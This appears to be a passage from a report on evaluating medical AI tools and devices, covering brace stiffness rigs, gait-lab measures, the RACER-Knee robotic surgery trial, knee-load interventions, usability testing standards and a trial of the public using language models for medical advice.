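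Some benchmarks already work partly in this way. *InclusionMed* includes one, CHI-Bench, with 75 tasks in healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. A run succeeds only if it passes both automatic checks on the workflow and a graded assessment. Realistic clinical versions would cost more, because they need a simulated hospital and continuing work from experts. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that developers could end up with agents that score well on process without giving better care.

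*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a 2026 paper on kidney medicine, goes further and gives process measures the main role, using patient outcomes only to confirm them. It argues that hospital admissions and declining kidney function depend on many things besides the AI agent and take a long time to show a difference, so a lack of early improvement in outcomes should not count as failure if the process has clearly improved. That is fair when earlier trials have established that the process helps, as with giving a proven drug sooner, but risky when the process is untested. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital could have followed its new policy perfectly, completed every check and paid for fewer treatments, and 30 more patients would have died.

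## Bench tests and gait-laboratory measurements

There is no reference standard for the right brace or insole, so developers of software that chooses or controls a physical device rely on mechanical measurements. They load the device in a machine, simulate it on a computer, or record how people move while using it.

### Mechanical choices that software makes

Brace stiffness is the simplest case, because the software picks one number. An insole designer chooses an angle, a thickness and a material for each part of the foot, and a program can compare far more combinations than a person could try on. Software can also propose a shape for a prosthetic socket, the cup that joins an artificial leg to the remaining limb.

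An exoskeleton is a wearable frame that helps move a joint, usually with a motor. Its controller uses sensors at the knee and under the foot to estimate the phase of the wearer's step, and continually adjusts the motor's push to match. If the estimate is wrong, the motor pushes at the wrong time. Karibzhanova (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Knee Exoskeleton for Gait Assistance and Rehabilitation*, reviewed 32 studies of knee exoskeletons. The most common controllers followed fixed rules for each phase of the step, while a few used machine learning or updated their settings as the person walked.

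In joint replacement, planning software uses a scan of the patient's leg to propose where the surgeon should cut the bone and place the implant. A robotic arm can then help the surgeon follow the plan.

Researchers have not agreed on how to judge artificial legs with motors, sensors or computer control. Shu, Luo and colleagues reviewed 180 reports on these devices in *Advances and Trends in Intelligent Lower-Limb Prostheses* (2026). They found that the measures of success varied between studies and that the reporting of how the devices fail had gaps.

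### Stiffness rigs

To measure the stiffness of an ankle-foot orthosis, a technician clamps its sole to an artificial foot and its calf band to an artificial shin. A motor or a person then bends the brace about an axis that represents the ankle joint, while sensors record the angle and the force. Multiplying the force by its distance from the axis gives the turning force.

A brace's stiffness is the slope of its graph of turning force against angle, but that graph is seldom a straight line. Many braces push back with less force as they straighten than as they bend, so the graph is a loop with no single slope. Engineers often fit one line to the part of the loop where the toes press down and another to the part where they lift. Hanging weights from the footplate and reading the angle is cheaper, but it misses the loop because the brace is still at each reading.

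Vaiciulis and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers on these methods, describe an experiment in which researchers measured the stiffness of 13 braces in five ways. The median difference between methods was 62%, or 27% when the hanging-weight method was left out. The four springs in Yamamoto's study of stroke patients ranged from 0.64 to 1.74 newton-metres per degree, which would put them about 0.37 apart if evenly spaced. At a stiffness of around 1.2, a 27% difference between rigs is about 0.32, nearly the gap between one spring and the next. A clinic that follows a program's recommended stiffness could therefore fit a noticeably different brace if its supplier uses another rig.

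There is no standard brace of known stiffness to check the five methods against, so nobody can say which was right. Vaiciulis and colleagues propose making such braces.

Most rigs also treat the ankle as a hinge that moves only up and down, although a real ankle tilts and twists too, and its axis shifts during the step. Vaiciulis and colleagues know of only five methods that bend a brace in more than one plane. In walking, the foot points down by about 20 degrees and up by about 15, but some rigs cover a range of only five degrees, and many move more slowly than a walking person's ankle. Testing the brace on a person's leg avoids some of these problems, but the measurement then includes the effects of skin, fat and muscle. Vaiciulis and colleagues found no study that directly compared the two approaches.

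### Repeated-load and wear machines

Someone who takes 5,000 steps a day bends a brace on one leg about 900,000 times a year. A repeated-load machine imitates this by repeatedly bending the brace at a set load until it cracks or reaches a target number of cycles. The result is the number of cycles the brace survived at that load. Daily life adds stairs, sweat, twisting and users of different weights, so the result applies only as far as the test resembles those conditions.

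Home use can reveal problems that a short laboratory visit would miss. Wang, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Designing, Manufacturing and Delivering 3D Printed Ankle‐Foot Orthoses*, reviewed 28 studies of printed braces. In one of them, three children and four adults wore printed braces for six weeks. Five of the seven braces broke and another showed signs of cracking, while the traditionally made braces showed no noticeable wear. In another study, a healthy man wore a printed brace for four months without damaging it. Neither study tested AI, but braces designed by a program that proposes lighter or more unusual shapes will carry the same risk.

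Makers of artificial hips test them for wear in machines called simulators. The machine presses the ball into the socket with a force that rises and falls as it does in walking, while rotating the joint. A warm fluid containing protein, usually diluted calf serum, takes the place of the body's own lubricant. Technicians stop the machine at intervals, then clean and weigh the parts to find how much material has worn away. Engineers often treat a million cycles as roughly a year of walking.

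The best-known failure of bench testing involved no AI. It was the metal-on-metal hip implant, which has a metal ball and socket. These implants wore very little in simulators, which was a large part of their appeal. The simulators measured wear correctly, but mostly with well-aligned parts, and surgeons could not always achieve that alignment. When a socket sat too steeply, the ball pressed on its rim, the film of lubricant broke down, and the joint shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. The FDA had cleared the total-hip version of DePuy's ASR implant as similar to devices already on sale, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

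### Finite-element simulation

A finite-element model is a computer simulation that divides an object into thousands of small pieces. To test an insole, engineers model the foot's bones, cartilage and soft tissue from a scan, give each material a stiffness, and apply the load of a standing or walking person. The program calculates how far each piece must deform for all the forces to balance. It then maps the stress (force per unit of area), including stress inside joints where nobody could place a sensor.

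*Finite element analysis of foot-insole biomechanics for insole design*, a 2026 review, covers three simulation studies of lateral wedges. These insoles are thicker along the outer edge, and doctors have used them for osteoarthritis of the inner knee. In the simulations, a wedge reduced stress on the cartilage and meniscus (a pad of cartilage) on the inner side. It also increased the load on the outer meniscus, raised pressure in the joint below the ankle, and moved peak forefoot stress from the second long bone to the fourth and fifth. The review warns of foot and ankle pain and new fracture risks.

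An optimising program that only minimises stress in the inner knee would not account for any of that unless its designers had included the other tissues in the calculation. The model also depends on assumed loads and tissue properties, and it calculates stress, which is only indirectly related to pain.

### Motion capture and the knee adduction moment

Motion capture is the standard way to measure how a device changes walking. Maikos, Sidiropoulos and colleagues (2026) used it to compare artificial feet in *Toward evidence-based prescription of prosthetic ankle-foot devices*. They placed 78 reflective markers on each participant, and cameras recorded each marker's position 120 times a second. Plates in the floor measured the force under the foot 1,200 times a second. Participants walked at three set speeds until the team had five good steps from each leg at each speed.

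Software then modelled the body as 15 rigid segments. Starting from the measured force at the foot, it worked up the leg, calculating the turning force at each joint that would account for the movement. Engineers call this inverse dynamics because it infers forces from motion.

In knee research, the best-known result of this calculation is the knee adduction moment. During a step, the ground pushes up on the foot, and the line of that push usually passes to the inner side of the knee. This tends to bow the leg outwards and squeeze the inner half of the joint. The moment is approximately

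knee adduction moment ≈ ground force × distance from the knee's centre to the line of force

A ground force of 800 newtons at a distance of 5 centimetres produces a moment of 40 newton-metres. The moment rises and falls during the step, typically with two peaks. Researchers report the peaks or the impulse, which is the area under the curve and so also reflects how long the load lasts.

*Predicting knee adduction moment response to gait retraining with minimal clinical data* explains why researchers use the knee adduction moment. It serves as a surrogate for the force between the joint surfaces, which they generally cannot measure in a living person. Osteoarthritis also progresses faster, on average, in people whose moment has a higher peak or impulse.

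The moment leaves out the muscles that cross the knee, which press the joint surfaces together when they tighten. If a person walks in a way that lowers the moment but tenses these muscles harder, the load on the cartilage will fall by less than the calculation suggests. The association with progression does not establish that reducing the moment slows the disease, let alone relieves pain. For example, bowed legs increase the moment and may also differ from straight legs in other ways.

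### Plantar pressure and metabolic cost

A pressure-sensing insole contains a grid of sensors that record the force on each part of the sole at every step. From these readings, software calculates the highest pressure in each region, the share of body weight passing through the heel or forefoot, and the path of the centre of pressure. In people with diabetes who have lost feeling in their feet, high pressure contributes to ulcers, so lowering it is fairly directly connected to the outcome. For knee complaints, the connection between foot pressure and the outcome is less direct.

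*A Study on the Effects of Lateral-Wedge Insoles on Plantar-Pressure Pattern* used a sensing insole to compare lateral wedges with ordinary insoles in people with knee osteoarthritis. Pressure on the forefoot and heel changed differently over time in the two groups. The ordinary-insole group also improved on the total score of WOMAC, a questionnaire on pain, stiffness and daily function. Without a comparison group, researchers could have credited that kind of improvement to the wedges.

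Metabolic cost is the energy a person spends on walking. Participants breathe through a mask for several minutes while a machine measures the oxygen they use and the carbon dioxide they give off, both in millilitres per second. A standard formula converts the two into watts:

power = 16.6 × oxygen used + 4.5 × carbon dioxide produced

Someone who consumes 14 millilitres of oxygen and produces 12 millilitres of carbon dioxide each second while walking uses about 286 watts. If the same person uses 100 watts standing still, walking accounts for the other 186. At 1.3 metres per second, that is about 143 joules per metre.

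Energy cost matters to people who tire quickly, and it can guide the choice of a device. Vaiciulis and colleagues describe a protocol that has patients walk with five brace stiffnesses and selects one based on their energy cost, speed and gait. But even if a brace lowers energy cost on a level laboratory track, the patient may stop wearing it because it rubs.

### Who takes part, and for how long

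Little of the laboratory evidence on exoskeletons in Karibzhanova's review comes from patients. Of the 32 studies, 22 tested healthy adults, eight tested patients and two tested only the machine. The 30 studies that tested people had 176 participants in total, 45 of them patients. More than half of the studies had five participants or fewer, and eight had only one. The largest, with 31, tested a sensor sleeve that gives no assistance.

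There is even less evidence for learned control. The review lists four studies in its category of predictive and learning-based control, including the sensor sleeve study. Only one of the four involved patients, and it had three, all with stroke.

The studies mostly reported better walking speed, step length or knee movement, or less muscular effort. Tests on healthy volunteers can show that a motor works and doesn't hurt anyone, but not that it helps a weak or stiff leg. Some of the sensors are also less reliable with the abnormal gait of people who need the device. Follow-up was rare. In the one randomised study, a crossover, ten people with spinal cord injury walked more efficiently with the powered knee than with conventional braces.

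The evidence on the printed braces in Wang's review is similarly limited. None of the 28 studies had more than 12 participants. Eight tested a single person, and eight tested only healthy people.

Short sessions are a problem because bodies adapt. In one study in Wang's review, two healthy people walked with printed braces of several stiffnesses. The total turning force at the ankle hardly changed from one brace to the next, which suggests that their muscles did less when the brace did more, though two people are too few to generalise from. A rig would have recorded a large difference between those braces, because it measures the brace without the muscles. Over months, muscles that do less may weaken, or a person may learn to use a device that felt awkward on the first day, so the stiffness that gives the fastest walk in one session may not be the best one later.

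### When normal-looking gait and patients' opinions diverge

Maikos and colleagues ran one of the larger trials of artificial feet. It had 106 participants who had lost a leg below the knee, and 91 completed it. Each tried three kinds of foot in random order, with a week to get used to each: a springy foot that stores and returns energy, one with a moving ankle joint, and one with a motor that adds push. The trial did not test decision software.

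Patients took six mobility tests, such as a six-minute walk, and answered questionnaires. The mobility tests showed no significant differences between the feet. In the 29 people who had motion capture, 19 gait measurements differed between the feet, mostly at the ankle, and the powered foot brought them closest to the values of people without amputations. Questionnaire scores were better for the feet without motors.

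Familiarity may explain part of that preference, since 87% of participants used their own springy foot in the trial. Both the patients and the prosthetists also knew which kind of foot was being tested. The comparison group was an imperfect standard for normal gait, because its 13 members had an average age of 38, while the patients averaged 60. Still, software that scored each foot by its closeness to healthy gait, as the program of Yi-Yoo and colleagues does for braces, would have tended to recommend the powered foot, while software that used the patients' answers would have tended to recommend the springy one. Nobody knows which recommendation would have left the patients better off after a year, because the trial gave them only a week with each foot.

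### RACER-Knee: greater precision, the same outcomes

The RACER-Knee trial, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, tested the whole chain from a mechanical improvement to a patient outcome. It tested Stryker's Mako system, a surgeon-controlled robotic arm, not an AI decision tool. The trial is relevant to planning software because both technologies are meant to benefit patients through better implant position.

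*RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) describes a study in which researchers randomised 339 patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis at ten UK hospitals between December 2021 and December 2023, 168 to robotic-arm surgery and 171 to surgery with conventional instruments. All 33 surgeons had used the robot before, and both groups received the same type of implant. To keep patients from guessing their group, everyone had the same scan before surgery, and the surgeons made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the robot's pins would have gone.

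The leg's final alignment was on average 2.0 degrees away from the surgeon's plan with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it.

The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when people notice their artificial joint less in daily life. HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026) reports average scores after 12 months of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After statistical adjustment, conventional surgery scored 1.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points in favour of conventional surgery to 4.5 in favour of the robot. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points, the smallest they considered meaningful, and the interval excludes a difference that large.

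Pain, walking and quality of life were also similar between the groups, and sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that robotic operations took about 10.5 minutes longer and cost around £950 more. Stryker paid the extra costs of robotic surgery in the trial but took no part in the analysis.

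There are several possible reasons why precision did not help. An improvement of 0.8 degrees may be too small for a patient to feel. Much of the pain that remains after knee replacement may have other causes. The plans may also be at fault, since surgeons chose their own alignment strategy and do not agree on the best one. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, said surgeons need to understand the ideal position better before they can take advantage of the robot's precision. The robot is scored on how closely it follows the plan, so its score can improve even if the plan is poor. A program that recommends a position for each patient might help surgeons choose better positions, but it would need its own trial, because the robot's precision does not measure the quality of the recommendation.

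Patients could also benefit later, if fewer implants wear out or loosen. The RACER-Knee team will follow its patients for ten years. So far, registry data show little sign of a large early effect. *Early revision rate in robotic-assisted versus conventional total knee arthroplasty* (Mäkelä, 2026) matched 1,318 robotic knee replacements in Finland with 1,318 conventional ones. After a year, 99.1% of the robotic group and 98.6% of the conventional group had not needed repeat surgery. The hazard ratio was 0.61, but its interval, from 0.28 to 1.34, includes both a large benefit and some harm. Repeat surgery for infection was less common in the robotic group, a difference that better alignment would not obviously explain.

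A much larger pair of studies used more than a million joint replacements from the UK's National Joint Registry. *Robotic hip and knee surgery does not reduce risk of repeat surgery* (2026) reports no overall reduction in early repeat surgery for either joint, but patients who had robotic hip replacements needed fewer further operations for problems with implant position. The robot may therefore have prevented the problem it was designed to prevent, but that problem caused too few of the repeat operations to change the overall rate. The studies compared patients whom surgeons had already chosen for one method or the other, and statistical matching balances only the differences that the registry records.

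### Two ways to lower the load on the knee

Lateral wedge insoles and foot-angle retraining, neither of which uses AI, both aim to reduce the knee adduction moment in people with osteoarthritis of the inner knee. However, trials of the two treatments reached different results on pain.

The wedge tilts the foot so that the force from the ground shifts outwards and passes closer to the centre of the knee. *Effects of laterally wedged insoles on symptoms and disease progression*, a randomised trial protocol, cites a study in which a 5-degree wedge lowered the moment by 6%. In the earlier example, this would reduce the 40 newton-metre moment by 2.4 newton-metres, the same as moving the line of force 3 millimetres closer to the knee.

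In a 2013 meta-analysis, Parkes and colleagues statistically combined the results of 12 trials of wedges. As *A Study on the Effects of Lateral-Wedge Insoles* recounts, people with wedges had less pain than the comparison groups taken together, but there was no significant difference in the trials that compared wedges with neutral (flat) insoles. Wedges may therefore help through cushioning or the expectation of relief, both of which flat insoles also provide. Later meta-analyses agree. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Ineffectiveness of lateral-wedge insoles on the improvement of pain and function*, found no advantage for wedges, and *Is the Wedged Insole an Effective Treatment Option* concludes that wedges can straighten the knee slightly but relieve pain no better than neutral insoles.

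Foot-angle retraining teaches people to walk with their toes turned slightly in or out, which also moves the line of force. Uhlrich and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Rheumatology*. HealthDay's *Personalized gait retraining beneficial for medial compartment knee OA* (2025) reports that 68 people took part, 34 in each group. Everyone attended six training visits and received live feedback on whether their foot was at a target angle, which was the angle that most reduced the person's knee adduction moment in the treatment group and the person's natural angle in the sham group.

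The retrained group had a lower knee load and less pain than the sham group. University of Utah's *New study shows gait retraining could significantly reduce knee pain from osteoarthritis* (2025) adds that the retrained group's cartilage deteriorated less over the year, and describes the pain relief as equivalent to medication. The trial had no medication group, so that comparison relies on other studies. Two people in the retrained group and one in the sham group dropped out because their knee pain had increased.

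The two sets of trials differ most clearly in whether each person's load fell. Wedge trials usually gave everyone a similar insole. Lewinson, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Reduced knee joint loading with lateral and medial wedge insoles*, pointed out that earlier trials had not controlled whether the moment fell, which might explain their mixed results, and planned a trial of 46 patients to test the reduction itself. People also respond differently to changes in foot angle. According to *Effects of Subject-Specific Robot-Guided Off-Axis Stepping Training*, more people achieve a lower peak with an individual angle than with one angle for everybody. Uhlrich's team chose the angle individually and excluded people whose load did not fall with any of the angles they tried. Their result therefore applies to people who respond mechanically, and a clinic that offered the training to every patient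 with a sore knee should expect a smaller average benefit.

The size of the reduction may also matter. An average drop of 6% could be too small to change pain, while choosing the best foot angle for each person can lower the load further. If size does matter, the wedge trials and the foot-angle trial are consistent, and the knee adduction moment is a reasonable target if the change is large enough.

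Turning the foot also changes how the muscles work and how load passes through the ankle and hip, and any of these changes could have affected the pain. Because the trial randomised people to a new way of walking, it supports the training as a treatment but cannot show that the change in the moment was the reason it worked. People whose target was their usual angle may also have guessed that they were in the sham group, and pain ratings are sensitive to expectation, though the cartilage scans are less open to that objection. This is one trial of 68 people, against a dozen or so trials of wedges. Testing whether a change in the moment reliably predicts a change in pain requires a statistical analysis of many trials, of the kind used to test surrogates.

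*Off-axis biomechanical alterations and related interventions in medial knee osteoarthritis*, a 2026 review, is similarly cautious about other ways of lowering the moment, such as leaning the trunk or widening the step. It calls for high-quality randomised trials to rule out placebo effects, and notes that leaning the trunk may use more energy and have uncertain effects on the hip and ankle.

Software could make individual targeting much cheaper. Finding a person's best foot angle currently takes a motion-capture laboratory, and *Predicting knee adduction moment response to gait retraining* explores whether a model could estimate the response from a few measurements that a clinic can take. Developers would naturally test such a model by comparing its predicted moment with the laboratory measurement. A close match would justify skipping the laboratory visit, but showing that the patients the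 model selects end up with less pain would take a trial that uses the model to choose their treatment.

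## Usability testing

An accurate program can still harm a patient if the clinician misreads the screen or enters the patient's weight in pounds when the program expects kilograms. Device makers look for such mistakes with usability tests. Researchers watch intended users carry out set tasks with a product, and record their errors, the time they take and their opinions. These tests cover the step of the test-treatment pathway where someone reads and interprets the tool's output.

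### Current standards

One of the two main documents manufacturers work from is IEC 62366-1, an international standard. The current version is the 2015 edition with a 2020 amendment. It sets out a process for developing and evaluating usability "as it relates to safety" (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2020). The process covers correct use and honest mistakes. It can help a manufacturer identify the risks of abnormal use, such as sabotage, but not assess or reduce them.

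The American counterpart is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The agency finalised it in 2016 and revised it on 3 August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that the revision updated the definitions and moved the advice on paperwork to a companion guidance, but left the process largely unchanged.

Neither document is specific to AI, but the German standards body DIN lists a project, *IEC/CD TS 62366-3* (2026), to write international guidance on usability engineering for devices that use AI and machine learning.

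### From task list to validation test

A manufacturer starts by breaking the use of a device into steps. The FDA's example is a home blood glucose meter, which takes seven steps to use, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For each step, the manufacturer asks what a user could get wrong, what harm would follow and how to prevent it.

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft that the agency has since finalised, defines a use error as an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect, that produces a result the user did not expect, and that causes or could cause harm. A fault in the device alone does not count. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or leaves it out, and harm includes compromised medical care. Reading a negative result could be a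 critical task for an AI stethoscope, because a doctor who takes "no heart failure detected" to mean a healthy heart might stop investigating a breathless patient.

During design, the team runs small, informal tests called formative tests. These usually involve five to eight people from each user group, according to slides from the US National Academies. Participants may think aloud while using a mock-up. Company employees can take part, though the FDA warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. The designers fix the problems they find and test again.

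The validation test comes at the end and uses the final design. Participants must represent the people who will use the device, and they must perform every critical task under realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, so a brace program for both therapists and patients would need at least 30. Thinking aloud is no longer acceptable, because people don't do it in ordinary use. Participants get the same training as real users would, then wait at least an hour before the test, since people forget what they have learned. Observers record errors and "close calls", which are mistakes that the user corrects in time. They then ask about warnings that they could not test by watching, and interview each participant about what went wrong.

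Usability tests have no numerical pass mark. The National Academies slides give the example of a target that 90% of first-time users can program a drip pump within five minutes, which the FDA would not accept as grounds for approval. Manufacturers had reported beating such targets without explaining the risk from the remaining failures. The FDA instead wants to know the cause of each serious error. In one of its hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing a drip line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews reveal that the on-screen options confused them and two participants who made no error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

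The companion guidance, in force since 1 August 2026, sets out how much of this work a manufacturer sends to the FDA. In the town hall transcript *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff discuss software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen, training and labelling unchanged, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary. This is sensible for errors caused by a confusing screen, but a new algorithm can also change how many alerts a doctor sees and how often they are right, and the doctor may trust or ignore them more than before.

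### Satisfaction questionnaires

The most common questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. After trying a product, users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and get the rating minus 1 as points, while even-numbered statements are unfavourable and get 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total points by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

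Here is an invented example for a therapist who has just tried a program that recommends brace stiffness:

| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
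| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **32 × 2.5 = 80** |

The usability researcher Jeff Sauro found an average score of 68 across about 500 studies, so 80 is a good score. A score of 80 doesn't mean that the therapist did 80% of the tasks correctly. None of the questionnaire's statements is about whether the recommended stiffness was right, or whether the therapist read it correctly.

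For physical devices, researchers often use QUEST 2.0, the Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology. People rate eight features of the device, including its weight, comfort and durability, from 1 to 5, and the full version adds four questions about the service they received. The rating closest to a patient outcome is how well the device meets their needs, but it is still an overall opinion.

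Farzad, MacDermid and colleagues (2026), in *Study protocol for a pilot randomized crossover trial*, plan to use QUEST alongside separate measures of pain and hand function. Their trial, which does not involve AI, will compare a 3D-printed thumb brace with a conventional one in 40 hands with arthritis at the base of the thumb. Participants will wear each brace for three weeks, in random order. Because QUEST scores satisfaction separately, the results could show that patients prefer one brace but have less pain in the other.

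### How closely satisfaction follows performance

People who like a product tend to perform better with it, but the link is weak. *Meta-analysis of correlations among usability measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) combined the raw data of 73 studies. The correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness, which includes errors, was 0.16, so satisfaction would account for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness. The correlation between satisfaction and speed was 0.20.

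Sauro and Lewis (2009) found stronger relationships in 90 usability tests when people rated each task separately. Correlations among ratings, errors, time and task completion were between 0.44 and 0.60. They fell to between 0.16 and 0.24 when people gave the product a single overall rating, as they do with SUS. Neither paper was specifically about medical products.

The link is weak partly because people often don't notice their own mistakes. The FDA describes a user who makes several errors in a validation test but has no complaints in the interview afterwards. This is why the agency does not allow interviews to replace observation.

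High usability ratings do not show that patients benefit. A therapist might rate the brace program highly because it saves ten minutes, long before anyone knows whether the patient falls less often. The person rating the tool is often not the one living with the result. Clinicians in Kenya praised AI Consult, a language model that checks their decisions, but their praise could not establish whether their patients recovered sooner. When patients rate a device themselves, their comfort matters in its own right and affects whether they keep wearing it.

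*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* identified ten studies of chatbots for symptom assessment and self-care. The studies relied mainly on what people said about the chatbots and how they intended to use them. Surveys found people very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis.

### What a test with 15 users can find

If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that one participant avoids it is 1 − p. The chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

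1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a test with 15 users, a problem that affects 10% of people has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of appearing at least once, but a problem that affects 1% has only a 14% chance.

| People affected | Found with 5 users | Found with 15 users | Found with 30 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 299 |
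| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 2,995 |

The popular rule that five users are enough comes from the 31% row. Nielsen and Landauer found in 1993 that the problems in the projects they studied affected 31% of users on average, according to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*. The rule works for problems about that common.

The FDA's minimum of 15 test users comes from *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), which tested 60 people on one piece of software and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. According to the FDA, groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. But these are percentages of the problems found by all 60 people. A mistake that one user in a thousand makes would probably not have occurred among the 60, so it would not count as missed.

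The formula also assumes that p is known, that every user is equally likely to meet a given problem and that one problem does not lead to another. The FDA states that none of these assumptions is true in practice. *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* (2013) reports that testing a prototype with 34 users revealed a smaller share of the problems than much of the literature would predict, partly because users differed so much. In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (2014), Borsci, Macredie and colleagues conclude that no number of testers fixed in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment. They propose using the results as they come in to decide when to stop testing.

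A small usability test with no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. If 15 people complete a task without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 15 succeed. Even an error that affects 1% of users would affect 500 people if 50,000 used the product.

Testers are more likely to see how people handle a rare situation if they stage it. If doctors seldom see a wrong recommendation, testers can give every participant one and watch who notices. This is probably the most important scenario to include when testing a decision tool. If every recommendation in the test is right, participants who agree with everything will do perfectly, and careful checking will only slow people down. Staging works only for situations the team has thought of, though, and the FDA notes that use errors often surprise analysts.

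### Why simulated tasks flatter a product

Test participants know that somebody is watching, have usually had recent training and have no other work to do at the same time. The FDA warns that they may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, a fairly typical study, twelve experienced nurses who had been trained on the pump worked through tasks in a simulated intensive care unit while researchers counted failures, near misses and requests for help. This is a good way to find design faults such as a badly placed button, but it would not show how a nurse manages the pump on a night shift while other alarms are sounding.

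Some usability studies deliberately leave out the clinical environment. *Evaluating a Shared Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Arrest* had 20 doctors and nurses test a tool for resuscitating children, and left out their usual surroundings to concentrate on the user, the task and the system. All the participants had experience of resuscitating children, in real cases or in training.

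A short session also cannot reproduce what users learn over months. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because earlier warnings were false. In the screening programme described earlier, eleven out of twelve alerts were false alarms, and a doctor might respond to the first few very differently from the two-hundredth. Participants also use the tool because a researcher gave it to them, so the test cannot show whether they would open it on a busy day.

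The FDA advises testing devices in actual use when simulation is inadequate, and gives artificial limbs and home dialysis machines as examples.

### A trial of the public using language models

The best evidence of how far a tool's own score can differ from its users' comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their design and analysis plan before they collected data.

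Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as real cases do.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted sites such as the National Health Service website. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario they chose a course of action and named the conditions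 that influenced their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, an experiment that they added after preregistration.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
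| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

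The gap in naming conditions is more striking, but the choice of action matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because it rewards long lists and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

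Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out details that the model needed. Seven of those participants supplied more later. Doctors ask questions to get missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

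The models also gave participants wrong suggestions alongside right ones, mentioning an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, one model reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

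Cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. The models usually reached the 60% pass standard on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

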